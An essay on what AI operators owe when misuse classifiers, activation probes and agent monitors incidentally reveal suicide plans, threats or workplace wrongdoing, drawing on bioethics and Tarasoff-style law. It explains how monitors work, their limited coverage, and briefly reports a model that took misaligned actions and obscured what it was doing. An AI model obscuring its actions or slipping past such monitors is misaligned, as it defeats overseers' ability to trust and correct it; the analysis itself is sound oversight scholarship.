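# Duties when AI monitoring tools incidentally reveal problems they were not built to detect

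## What an incidental finding is and what AI monitoring tools can see

An incidental finding is a result outside the purpose for which someone used a tool or ran a test. The term comes from medicine, where a scan of one organ often shows a problem in a nearby one. Companies that run AI systems now have incidental findings too, because the automated tools they use to monitor how people use those systems and how the systems behave also reveal things nobody was looking for.

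In a hypothetical case, a company screens conversations with its chatbot for people who want malware, using a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. A user asks for a script that will wipe a laptop and lock every account on it on a set date, and the classifier flags the request as probable malware. The employee who opens the conversation finds that the user is planning suicide and wants to leave nothing on the laptop for the family to see. The classifier worked as intended, but the company now also knows that a person is in danger, which it was not screening for.

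### The Bioethics Commission's categories

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which advised President Obama. Its *Anticipate and Communicate* (2013) begins with two brain scans. In one, a researcher scanning a healthy medical student for a memory study noticed a mass, and the student credits the treatment that followed with saving her life. In the other, doctors treating a woman who had collapsed during a marathon came across a small tumour that might never affect her health. She had since watched it anxiously for almost ten years.

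Earlier definitions of "incidental" conflicted. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) even applied the word to the results of a deliberate search. Most people used it to mean "unexpected", which the Commission thought too narrow. Blood typing and genetic tests reveal fairly often that a man is not a child's biological father, so the Commission wrote that it would be "disingenuous" to call that result unanticipated. The Commission instead classifies findings by whether the practitioner was looking for the result and whether anyone could have known that the test might produce it. The medical examples below are the Commission's, and the AI examples are invented.

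| Kind of finding | What happens | Medical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | The tester looks for A and learns about A | A test of a child's immunity before a chickenpox vaccination | The malware classifier flags a request for ransomware |
| Incidental, anticipatable | The tester looks for A and learns B, which people already knew the test could show | Tests on a kidney donor and recipient reveal that the two are not biologically related, as they had believed | The malware classifier flags the user who is planning suicide |
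| Incidental, unanticipatable | The tester looks for A and learns C, which nobody then knew the test could show | A genetic-testing company identifies a health risk from a gene link that scientists discovered after the customer sent in the sample | New research shows that a company's stored malware scores also reveal when the model recognised a test as a test |
| Secondary | The tester looks for A and, on expert advice, also looks for D | A laboratory sequencing genes for one purpose also checks for variants behind 24 traits that the ACMG listed | Reviewers of malware flags also check each conversation for suicide risk, on the advice of the company's clinicians |

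The Commission added the category "discovery findings" for tests with no particular target, such as the whole-body "wellness scan". Nothing found by such a test counts as incidental, because the customer asked for a search for any problem.

A finding is anticipatable if people know it can happen, even if it is unlikely. A company that screens millions of conversations can anticipate that some will come from people in crisis, whatever it built the screen to catch. The Commission expected practitioners to plan for anticipatable findings, but the plan need not be to disclose them. Many ethicists argue, for example, that doctors should often not disclose misattributed paternity. For unanticipatable findings, the Commission asked only that practitioners respond appropriately when one arises. It also expected some anticipatable findings to become secondary findings as expert panels decide which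 results are worth looking for.

### Three kinds of monitor

What a tool can turn up by accident depends on what it reads.

A misuse classifier scores conversations for breaches of a provider's usage rules, using the user's messages, the model's replies and any uploaded files. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists several techniques that the company uses. The narrowest is hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, so it can find only files that are already known. A much broader technique is to have a second language model read the whole conversation. The operator writes an instruction describing the forbidden conduct and attaches the conversation, and a program converts the model's answer into a yes or no. Because the model reads everything the user wrote, a differently worded instruction would have it flag a suicide plan instead of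 malware. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service.

An interpretability probe avoids most of that cost by reading the model's internal activity and not its text. As a language model processes a conversation, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at every layer of the network. To build a probe, engineers:

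1. run many conversations, labelled harmful or harmless, through the model and save the activations from a middle layer;
2. train a small classifier on those numbers until it can tell the two groups apart;
3. attach it to the live model and choose a threshold above which a score counts as a flag.

In the simplest version, the linear probe, training produces a list of weights w. For a conversation of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the score is an average:

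score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

A standard function then converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 to compare with the threshold. Averaging can miss one harmful passage in a very long document because the passage barely changes the mean. One remedy that Kramár and colleagues tested is to pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that a probe uses activations the model computes anyway, so it can score every token while the model is still replying. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) describes software that lets a probe stop a reply before the next token appears, and lists deception, harmful intent and toxicity among the properties probes can detect.

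A malware probe produces one number about one property, so nobody could learn of a suicide plan from the probe alone. The incidental finding comes later, when a person or a language model reads the conversation that the probe picked out. This reading is a normal part of the design. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds. Their system clears cases below the lower one, flags cases above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. The probe and the language model together made fewer errors than either did alone, with about 8% of cases going to the language model. Google has since put misuse probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini.

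The third kind, the agent monitor, watches AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. It reads the log of those actions and sometimes the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before acting. The monitor is usually another language model, and it often reads the log after the agent has acted. Of the three kinds, this one probably has the most opportunity for incidental findings, because an agent working in a firm's email or accounts copies parts of them into its log. A monitor looking for sabotage by the model may therefore come across fraud by the firm's staff.

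A monitor can reveal unexpected problems only in the activity it covers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document of that name, one of Anthropic's monitors covers 25% of the consequential actions of its common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. Chains of thought may also become less informative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Astra model does more without written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6, and has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. One response is to put probes on agents too. The design in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reads an agent's activations before each action, estimates how risky the action is, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for review.

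### From a flag to a referral

A flag is only an automatic signal. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a trained reviewer reads the flagged ChatGPT exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules (which may lead to a ban), or pass the case up for closer review. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff rate the risk against structured criteria. If they see an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police.

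Unlike a ban, an alert or a referral involves someone besides the company and the user, and the finding determines who. If a parent has linked a teenager's account to their own, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress without sharing the conversation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* states that the company reports child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Under that policy, the chatbot would have directed the user in the invented case to a crisis line.

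Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes a change that lets ChatGPT end a chat automatically, without a reviewer, when the user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats.

Flagged material may also never reach a human reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the flagged traffic. A model that Anthropic later ran over the affected conversations marked 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from the company's own teams. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a team at OpenAI that is too small to keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. At Anthropic,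 a filter reduces the agent monitors' flags to about 50 agent records a week, which researchers read by hand. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the company acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage. These gaps make it harder to say what a company "knows", because its software may have registered something that no employee has seen.

### What the monitors turn up

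The findings fall into three groups.

- **Users in crisis or threatening others.** The person at risk, or the person who poses the risk, is the one typing.
- **Wrongdoing by third parties.** A user describes abuse by a relative, say, or an agent sorting invoices brings up signs of embezzlement. The suspect may never have used the system or agreed to its terms.
- **Misbehaviour by the model.** In a 2026 risk report Anthropic disclosed that a model had been willing to take misaligned actions (ones that go against its developer's intentions) to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing.

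Privacy matters a great deal when the finding concerns a user and much less when it concerns the model. But a company that reports its own model's deception is reporting on itself, which gives it a motive to stay silent that it lacks when an outsider is responsible.

These findings are incidental to different degrees. The suicide plan in the malware case is plainly outside the tool's purpose. A planned shooting flagged by a violence classifier is harder to place. OpenAI's rules forbid using its products for threats, terrorism or violence, so its classifiers are supposed to detect violent content, and a flag on such content is a primary finding for rule enforcement. But enforcing account rules is a different job from preventing crimes, because closing the account completes the enforcement and may still leave the intended victim in the same danger.

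A tool's purpose can also widen. In a February 2026 letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI wrote that it had changed its protocol for referring violent cases to the police. By April, its reviewers were asking whether a user might carry out an act of violence, as well as whether the user had broken a rule. In the Commission's terms, an anticipatable finding had become something close to a secondary one. An operator therefore cannot limit its duties by describing its tool's purpose narrowly, because they also depend on what its reviewers check for and what it already knows the tool tends to reveal.

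### Four separate questions

Arguments about these findings often run together four questions that can have different answers.

Whether the operator may look is a question of privacy and consent. The user in the invented case accepted terms that allow screening for misuse, but it is not obvious that those terms allow an employee to read about a planned suicide.

One question is whether the company should have been searching for suicide risk all along, or should read the traffic that its monitors skip. In a 2026 letter, US Rep. Casar's office pressed Anthropic on this point, asking whether it had collected network logs from certain test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

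An OpenAI policy that took effect on 1 January 2026 limits what the company gives governments that request user data. The policy requires either valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone faces an emergency involving death or serious physical injury. The emergency clause permits disclosure but does not oblige the company to volunteer anything.

A company can act on an incidental finding without disclosing a user's words to an outsider, for example by ending a chat, showing a crisis number or correcting a faulty model. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats against others to the police, and in April 2026 it wrote "we notify law enforcement". The later wording is much firmer, but it still describes the company's own practice rather than a legal duty.

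An operator can be permitted to look for problems or disclose them without being obliged to. A duty to act on whatever one finds, with no duty to look, is awkward because a company can then shrink its obligations by sampling less traffic, telling reviewers to read only the part about malware, or switching the monitor off.

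## Ethical arguments for and against a duty to act

Bioethicists have argued since the early 2000s about where a duty to act on incidental findings comes from, mostly over what medical researchers owe the people they scan or sequence. Some base the duty on an obligation to rescue that everyone has, and others base it on the access a person has given to their private information. The choice matters for monitoring because it affects whether a duty to act on problems makes sense without a duty to look for them.

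### Easy rescue

In an example by the philosopher Peter Singer, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Saving the child means muddy clothes, and almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to walk on. The duty of easy rescue generalises from such cases. Applied to incidental findings, the argument is:

1. Anyone who can prevent serious harm to another person at little cost ought to do it.
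2. Some incidental findings, such as a suicide plan, give the operator a good chance of preventing serious harm.
3. Acting on them costs the operator little.
4. The operator therefore ought to act on them.

People owe this duty to strangers as much as to friends, so it covers both a user in danger and a person whom a user threatens. It has wide support among those who oversee medical research. Berkman (2022), in *Incidental Findings and Next-Generation Genomic Sequencing*, reports a survey in which 65% of ethics-board members thought researchers sometimes had to disclose genetic incidental findings and another 13% thought they always did. The most popular reason, which 84% accepted, was a duty to warn.

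In *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020) put two limits on the burden a duty to rescue can impose. The burden must be small compared with the expected benefit, and it must be "reasonably bearable" however large the benefit is. They consider an institution's burden bearable if the rescue does not seriously jeopardise its main work. Expected benefit is the size of the benefit weighted by its probability, so the duty can apply even when the attempt will probably fail. Handing the problem to someone better placed also counts as rescue, as when a bystander calls an ambulance after a hit-and-run.

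Other writers accept a duty only when there is an imminent risk of death or extreme harm. This duty would cover a user who plans to take an overdose tonight, but probably not one whose messages show a slowly worsening eating disorder. The broader duty that Koplin and colleagues defend covers both, as long as some easy action would help.

The condition that a rescue be easy is harder to meet than it looks, because the easiest response may not be the effective one. Showing a crisis number takes almost no effort but may achieve little. Sending the police to someone's home may save a life, but it takes staff time to get right and can do serious harm if the flag is wrong. An operator therefore has to judge separately whether each response is an easy rescue, and the same finding may oblige it to show the number but not to call the police.

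Some bioethicists think the duty covers only one-off emergencies, whereas a company with millions of users will come across people in danger every day. Koplin and colleagues reply with the example of a walker who finds a toddler drowning in a pond for the tenth time in ten days. They argue that the tenth child has the same claim to help as the first. The rescuer's capacity still limits the duty, since the total burden must stay bearable, but that limit is high for a large AI company.

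### Partial entrustment

The duty of rescue applies regardless of any relationship between the rescuer and the person in need. The philosopher Henry Richardson and Leah Belsky thought this was incomplete, and in 2004 they proposed the partial entrustment view, under which access to someone's private information creates limited duties of care towards that person. Their view is a middle position between treating a medical researcher as the participant's personal doctor, responsible for the whole of their health, and treating the researcher as a pure scientist who owes participants no care beyond what the study needs.

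In *Incidental Findings and Ancillary-Care Obligations*, Richardson explains the idea with a lawyer called Marvin. On a long flight, Marvin's neighbour describes a lawsuit he plans to file. Marvin realises that the claim will lapse in three days, but he is tired and goes to sleep without telling him. In another version, the man is a prospective client in Marvin's office, and Marvin turns down the case, again without mentioning the deadline. Richardson thinks Marvin breaches a special obligation only in the office, because there he had agreed, as a professional, to receive the information.

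Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People have a right to keep some information private, so anyone who wants it needs their permission.
2. Whoever seeks and accepts that permission takes on some responsibility for responding to what it reveals.
3. Incidental findings are among the things it reveals.
4. Whoever accepted the permission therefore has a duty to respond to an incidental finding, if the person's claim to help is strong enough.

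The scope of the duty depends on the permission the researchers needed, whatever the consent form covered. Researchers who scan the lower torso to study the colon need permission to see the whole lower torso. If they asked only about the colon and then notice a tumour elsewhere in the scan, they still have to deal with it. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not escape a duty by writing narrow terms of service, or acquire extra duties merely by writing broad ones.

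Five factors then determine how strong the claim is:

- how much difference help would make to the person;
- how far the person depends on the researcher for it;
- how intense and long-lasting their relationship is;
- whether the researcher owes the person gratitude for taking on risk or inconvenience;
- what helping would cost the research, which counts against the claim.

In Richardson's easy case, a research team finds worms in the children it is studying and has cheap, effective pills to treat them. A harder case comes from Benin, where researchers testing a vaginal microbicide found that a participant had an ectopic pregnancy and needed urgent surgery. The nearest suitable hospital was in a neighbouring country's capital. The researchers decided to pay for the operation, but Richardson doubts that they had to, given the cost to the study.

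In Richardson's view, duties of entrustment do not depend on what either side believes about the arrangement. This makes the view easier to apply to software, since few people who open a chatbot think about entrustment. It is also a weak point. *Ancillary care in clinical trials* (2011), a reader's letter in the BMJ, objects that participants may believe they have handed over responsibility fully, whatever the researcher thinks. A user who confides in a chatbot every night may believe the same. Richardson can reply that promises create separate and stricter duties, so a company that advertises its product as looking out for users in distress may owe them more than entrustment alone would require.

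Hayashi (2019), in *Ancillary Care Obligations of Medical Researchers*, calls partial entrustment the most influential model of such duties but notes that its limited scope remains controversial. Graham, Hallowell and Savulescu (2021), in *A Just Standard*, object on more practical grounds that the model gives an ethics committee little to write into a policy. If a low-quality scan shows something that is probably harmless, one researcher might refer the participant to a doctor to be safe while another stays silent to avoid needless anxiety, and both could be complying with the model. This objection also applies to AI companies, which need rules that hundreds of reviewers can follow consistently.

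Richardson gives an "unqualified 'no'" to the question of whether researchers have a duty to search for further problems. The duty of care is a remedy for the privacy the participant gave up, and searching would take away more of that privacy. Unread information in a scan's data file is not yet a finding, because nobody is aware of it.

Richardson, however, limits what people may do to avoid finding things. Researchers may redesign their software to display only the colon if that helps them read the scan. If they do it solely to escape responsibility for what they would otherwise see, Richardson compares them to someone who gets drunk at the beach to avoid having to rescue anyone. For AI operators, this means they may narrow a monitor to save money or protect users, but not to avoid duties. The distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, since a company that hides the surrounding conversation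 from its reviewers can always cite privacy.

### Is there a duty to look?

Most bioethicists have agreed with Richardson that researchers need not search for incidental findings. *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings* (Bunnik, van Bodegom and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with Dutch researchers who shared this view but thought researchers had to act on anything they did find. In practice the distinction was unclear, and three PhD students from two imaging centres in one city disagreed about whether the rules required them to check scans for abnormalities or only to report any they happened to notice.

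Koplin, Savulescu and Vears think the line is also hard to defend. They argue:

1. Researchers must disclose some incidental findings because disclosure brings a large expected benefit at a small cost.
2. If searching also brings a large expected benefit at a small cost, the same reason applies to searching.
3. Searching will sometimes meet that description.
4. Researchers will therefore sometimes have to search.

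The usual objection to a duty to investigate is that the duty of rescue applies only to emergencies one comes across. The paper answers with two cases. In the first, a walker sees someone struggling in a fast river and has a 50% chance of reaching them with a life preserver. In the second, a walker beside a slow river hears a cry that has a 50% chance of being a prank, and would have to walk to a bridge to find out. If the cry is real, the rescue is certain to work. Both walkers have a 50% chance of saving a life with trivial effort, so if the first must throw the life preserver, the second must go and look. Nobody has to patrol the oceans for swimmers in trouble, but someone fishing near a cruise ship that has just sunk should search for survivors.

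The bridge comparison refutes the claim that rescue never involves looking. It is a weaker answer to Richardson's worry about privacy, because walking to a bridge intrudes on nobody. Koplin and colleagues reply that entrustment covers only the duties that come from being a researcher, and that researchers also have the ordinary duty of rescue. They accept that if participants are entitled to refuse secondary findings, researchers should search for them only with participants' consent. That makes consent more important for searching than for acting on what one already knows.

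Gliwa and Berkman (2013) had earlier reached a similar conclusion from the researcher's duties of care. They argue that a duty to look arises when the medical benefit is high, the burden on researchers is low, and participants are unlikely to get the information elsewhere. The last condition explains why Berkman writes in his slides that a duty to look probably does not exist now or in the distant future, "but perhaps in the near future". Once every clinic offers cheap sequencing, people will presumably no longer depend on researchers for it. A chatbot provider may meet that condition for longer, because nobody else can read what a user has told only the chatbot.

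Koplin and colleagues would not excuse an operator from acting merely because a health service ought to do the job. In their example, a bystander has to save a drowning child when a lifeguard says he is too tired. But they concede that genomics researchers may have no duty at present to search for variants linked to serious, treatable disease, since analysis is still expensive and its benefits uncertain. On one estimate, about 1.7% of people carry such a variant in a list of 56 genes. Koplin and colleagues argue that researchers should search for these variants if doing so took only the push of a button.

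Koplin, Turner and Savulescu, in *The duty to look for incidental findings in imaging research*, extended the argument to scans. Nix (2026), in *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies: Never Easy, Rarely Rescue*, replies that looking at research scans is unlike pulling a child from a pond. Nix counts a rescue as easy only if it is virtually certain to benefit the endangered person and to place little burden on either that person or the rescuer.

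Much of the evidence comes from a UK Biobank study of 1,000 volunteers, 21 of whom turned out to have a serious condition. The study compared radiographers, who operate the scanners, with radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images. Nix counts the radiographers' original flags, while Graham and colleagues count only those that remained after a radiologist checked them.

| Who reviewed the scans | People flagged | Serious conditions found | False positives | Serious conditions missed |
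|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographers alone | 66 | 5 | 61 | 16 |
| Radiographers, then a radiologist checking their flags | 18 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Radiologists reading every scan | 179 | 21 | 158 | 0 |

Finding every serious case therefore meant alarming 158 people unnecessarily. Nearly everyone who was told of a finding went on to have a clinical assessment, and many reported harm to their emotional well-being, finances, insurance or work. Some correct findings also did little good. In one study that Nix cites, 93 of 98 people with a symptomless cyst in one part of the brain had not needed surgery after ten years. Better scans and full medical histories would reduce the errors, but Nix thinks most studies could not afford them.

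Nix's demand for virtual certainty goes too far. Most people would say, rightly, that the walker has to throw the life preserver even with a 50% chance of reaching the swimmer. But Nix is right that a search can hurt the person it is supposed to help, whereas a rescue cannot seriously hurt the child in the pond. Koplin and colleagues accept that some disclosures do more harm than good, and think researchers should search only for findings that deserve disclosure. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often a search does more good than harm, which depends on the test.

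Graham and colleagues avoid this calculation by asking what participants are entitled to. They argue that publicly funded researchers must not deprive people of the basic care that the state owes them. In most rich countries, healthy people are not entitled to brain screening, so the researchers need not search. The argument hardly applies to AI companies, which are mostly private and do not act for the state.

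### What changes when detection is cheap

If cost is the main obstacle to a duty to look, automation should remove it. Cyphers, Krishnasamy and Weintraub, in *AI and Incidental Findings*, make this argument about radiology reports. A radiologist may note a lump in the lung while examining a scan of the abdomen, and the doctor who ordered the scan may never tell the patient. Lawsuits over missed lung findings alone cost the US health industry $43 million a year in settlements. The argument is:

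1. Hospitals ought to check past reports for missed findings if checking costs little and could greatly benefit patients.
2. Checking used to require staff to read every report, which would have taken them away from current patients.
3. Software can now read the reports with little staff time.
4. Hospitals therefore ought to run it on recent reports.

At Northwestern University, software flagged 5.15% of new scans, or 68 a day, as needing follow-up on the lungs. It correctly identified 77.1% of the scans that needed follow-up and 99.5% of those that did not. Cyphers and colleagues limit the duty to recent reports, because an old finding may have become untreatable or turned out to be harmless. They would also excuse a small hospital if the follow-up work would overwhelm its staff.

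The excuse for small hospitals exposes a gap in the argument, since software makes it cheap to spot a finding but not to deal with one. Graham and colleagues cite an estimate that a radiologist can review a research scan for about $25, which many studies can already afford. The larger expense comes afterwards, when a doubtful result leads to further tests. AI monitoring has a similar imbalance, because probes take little compute to run but somebody has to decide what to do about the flags and bear the consequences of mistakes.

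Also, the software in the radiology case only detects that nobody followed up on a lump that a radiologist had already seen and recorded. The closest equivalent in AI monitoring is a backlog of flags that no reviewer has opened. The Pulitzer Center's account of an overstretched OpenAI team suggests such a backlog. The case for sorting it by urgency is strong, because the intrusion has mostly happened already and somebody in it may need help. Running a new classifier on everyone's conversations is a bigger step, because it would be a new intrusion.

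Cheaper monitoring strengthens the duty to look for problems, but only where the flags are accurate and the operator can also afford to respond. An operator that could once say that searching cost too much now has to show that reviewing the flags would be too burdensome, or that the search would harm users. Lower computing costs do not make the loss of privacy any less serious. A program that reads everything and shows staff only the worst cases is arguably less intrusive than a person reading at random, but strangers still read the conversations of people it flags by mistake.

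### The case for restraint

An operator that has read a user's suicide plan cannot undo the loss of privacy, but it can still protect confidentiality by limiting whom it tells. Showing a crisis number in the chat breaks no confidence, telling a parent breaks it partly, and referring the case to the police breaks it badly. A reasonable rule would be to choose the response that discloses least among those likely to work.

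Confidentiality is hardest to keep when a user threatens someone else. Under partial entrustment, the operator owes its special duty to the user, who granted access. The intended victim granted no access, so only the duty of rescue protects them. In *Tarasoff*, a case about a therapist whose patient had threatened to kill a woman, a California court likewise weighed confidentiality against the victim's safety. If the threat is credible and grave, the duty of rescue should take priority, because a person's life matters more than the privacy of someone else's messages.

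A person may also have declined help in advance. Berkman (2022), in *The Ethics of Genetic Incidental Findings*, discusses a patient who declines all incidental results before her doctors discover a high inherited risk of colon cancer. Berkman would respect such a refusal only if the patient clearly understood what she was turning down, and presents evidence that many do not. Of 83 people who had declined secondary findings, 41 changed their minds when researchers asked again, and three quarters of those 41 wrongly believed they had accepted the first time. If people misremember their choices on a medical consent form this often, accepting a chatbot's terms of service is very weak evidence of what a user would want in a crisis.

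The harm to people wrongly flagged can be put into a simple inequality. Let p be the share of flags that are correct, B the benefit of acting on a correct flag, and H the harm of acting on a wrong one. Leaving aside the operator's own costs, acting does more good than harm on average when

pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H).

Suppose that a mistaken police visit does a tenth as much harm as a justified one does good. The police should then go only if more than about 9% of such flags are correct. The radiographers' flags in the UK Biobank study would fall just short of that threshold, with 5 of 66 correct (about 8%), while the flags that a radiologist had checked would exceed it easily, with 5 of 18 correct (about 28%). If an unnecessary crisis message does only a thousandth as much harm as a useful one does good, one correct flag in a thousand is enough to justify sending it.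 These estimates of harm are invented, but whatever the exact figures, mild responses need little evidence and severe ones need a second check. A second check cannot find the 16 serious cases that the radiographers never flagged.

### Three operators compared

The same finding can create a strong duty for one operator and almost none for another, depending on each operator's relationship with the person, what access the person consented to, and how much the operator can help.

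| | Chatbot provider | Employer running an agent monitor | Researcher reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Direct, and sometimes long | Close with staff, often none with outsiders in the agent's files | None |
| Consent | The user accepted the terms | Staff can hardly refuse, and outsiders may not know | Passed on by whoever collected the data |
| Ability to help | Can respond in the chat at once, but may not know who or where the user is | Knows its staff and controls the workplace | Can alert whoever holds the users' names |

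A chatbot provider resembles Marvin in his office. It invites people to type and accepts permission to screen what they write, so a suicide plan found during a malware check is within the scope of its duty. The user's claim to help is also strong, because a life is at stake, the user may have told nobody else, and responding in the chat takes little effort. Under both accounts, the provider must therefore at least respond there. They disagree about whether it should also search more widely for such plans. Richardson would object to a wider search, whereas the rescue argument supports one if the flags are reliable enough. The rescue argument seems stronger, at least for suicide risk, because the provider already screens the conversations and its first response can stay inside the chat.

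An employer might use a monitor to check whether an AI agent is sabotaging the company's email system. A reviewer reading the agent's log might then find one message saying that the safety guard on a factory press is broken and another in which an employee mentions cancer treatment. The broken guard calls for an easy rescue, since somebody could lose a hand and the employer can stop the machine. The reviewer should not act on the message about cancer treatment, because the employee has not asked for help and could suffer if a manager found out.

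Employers will need little encouragement to act on theft from the company. A duty matters more for findings that would cost them money to act on, such as a broken safety guard or unpaid overtime. Employees' weak consent to monitoring does not release employers from this duty, because on Richardson's view the duty depends on the permission employers needed. Weak consent is, however, a strong reason not to search more widely, which would mean going through the correspondence of people whose jobs the employer controls.

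A researcher reading a model's activations may work with stored conversations that have no names attached. The researcher may have a duty to act once they open some of these conversations to check a probe and read a suicide plan.

Bioethicists disagree about whether researchers who reuse samples or data owe anything to the people who contributed them. Richardson and Cho (2012) argue that the collector needed the contributor's consent to share the samples, and that whoever receives them takes on the responsibilities attached to that consent. In their view, the duty remains after names are removed, as long as somebody can still reconnect them to the samples. They consider it weaker than the original collector's duty, though, because the new researcher has no relationship with the contributor and making contact is harder. *Taking it to the bank* agrees that this model seems to fit in many respects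 but raises a concern about how strong the resulting duty is. Berkman rejects the argument, holding that contributors entrust nothing to researchers who reuse de-identified data. Graham and colleagues doubt that a data scientist who trains an algorithm on brain scans could recognise an abnormality or should have to judge its importance.

That last doubt is weaker for conversations, since understanding a suicide plan takes no medical training. The disagreement also matters less in practice. Richardson asks only that researchers do their part, which here means telling the company that holds the users' names. If the conversation is recent, that takes one message and might save a life, so the duty of easy rescue requires it even if Berkman is right about entrustment. If the conversation is a year old, it may be too late to rescue anyone. Berkman also warns that researchers should not strip names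 from data solely to avoid having to report what they find, and this warning applies to AI laboratories too.

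## What statutes and courts require once a problem is known

A passer-by who ignores a drowning child usually breaks no law in the United States. American courts generally impose a duty to help only on people who created the danger or who have a special relationship with the victim or the person threatening the victim. Legislatures have added narrower duties. Almost all of these begin when someone knows of a problem, so the obligations of a monitoring tool's operator depend heavily on what the law counts as knowing.

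### Actual and constructive knowledge

A law that requires actual knowledge binds an operator only once it knows of the problem, while one that accepts constructive knowledge also binds an operator that should have known.

Suppose a malware classifier flags a conversation in which the user also writes that he will shoot his brother on Friday. If a reviewer reads the message, the company has actual knowledge, because courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to their employer. If no one opens the flag for a week, the company probably lacks actual knowledge, because no person has read the threat. A court that accepts constructive knowledge would ask whether a reasonable company would have opened the flag in time. If no tool flagged the conversation, the brother's family would have to show that the company should have been searching for threats.

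In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, so deliberately avoiding knowledge of a problem is not always a defence. The defendant must have believed that a fact was very probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that told its reviewers to stop reading any conversation that mentioned a gun might meet both conditions, but one that sampled little of its traffic probably would not.

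The choice of knowledge standard largely determines whether the operator has a duty to look for problems. Under an actual-knowledge rule, the operator must act on findings but need not search for them, an arrangement Richardson defends on ethical grounds. A constructive-knowledge rule pressures the operator to review its flags promptly, and perhaps to build better tools.

### *Tarasoff* and its limits

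The best-known American duty to act on a discovered threat comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They asked the campus police to detain him, but the police released him after he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. He later killed her, and her parents sued.

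In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines that a patient is seriously dangerous, or who "should determine" this, must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. The words "should determine" cover constructive knowledge, so a therapist who misses a danger that a competent colleague would have recognised can also be liable. Knowledge alone did not create the duty, however. The campus police also knew about the threat, but the court found that they had no such duty because they had no special relationship with either the patient, Poddar, or the victim, Tarasoff.

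California courts soon limited the duty to warn. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeal court refused to extend it to a patient's risk of suicide, although a therapist can still be liable for treating a suicidal patient carelessly. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the state's Supreme Court found that a county had no duty to warn when it released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood.

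The legislature narrowed the duty further in 1985. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the statute concerns serious threats a patient actually communicated against a reasonably identifiable victim. This largely replaces the "should determine" standard with something close to actual knowledge. A therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

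In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), the Washington Supreme Court allowed a claim even though the patient had not threatened the people he attacked, because a jury might find that they were foreseeable victims. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it and four that recognise no such duty. States therefore differ on whether a warning should be compulsory, even for a profession trained to assess dangerous people.

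### Should AI companies have a similar duty?

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes a narrow version of the *Tarasoff* duty for companies that offer chatbots to the public. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. *Tarasoff* imposes a duty on someone who has special knowledge of a danger and a particular responsibility for the person who poses it.
2. An AI company can be in a similar position when its classifier flags a user and an employee reads the conversation.
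3. Warning someone costs a company less than it costs a therapist, because the law imposes weaker duties of confidentiality on technology companies.
4. The company should therefore have to take reasonable steps to protect the people at risk, such as restricting the account or alerting the police or an emergency contact.

The duty would cover conversations that automated systems flag as dangerous. Lior expects companies to respond by making all other conversations inaccessible to their staff, which would protect most users' privacy. The duty would also let courts decide whether the company acted negligently, a familiar question, without first settling whether a chatbot is a "product" with a defect. Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm, which goes beyond *Bellah*.

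In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father sued in March 2026 after his son's suicide. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior thinks that so many flags could support a duty to protect him. But if no employee opened them, the father would have to show constructive knowledge, meaning that Google should have known of the danger.

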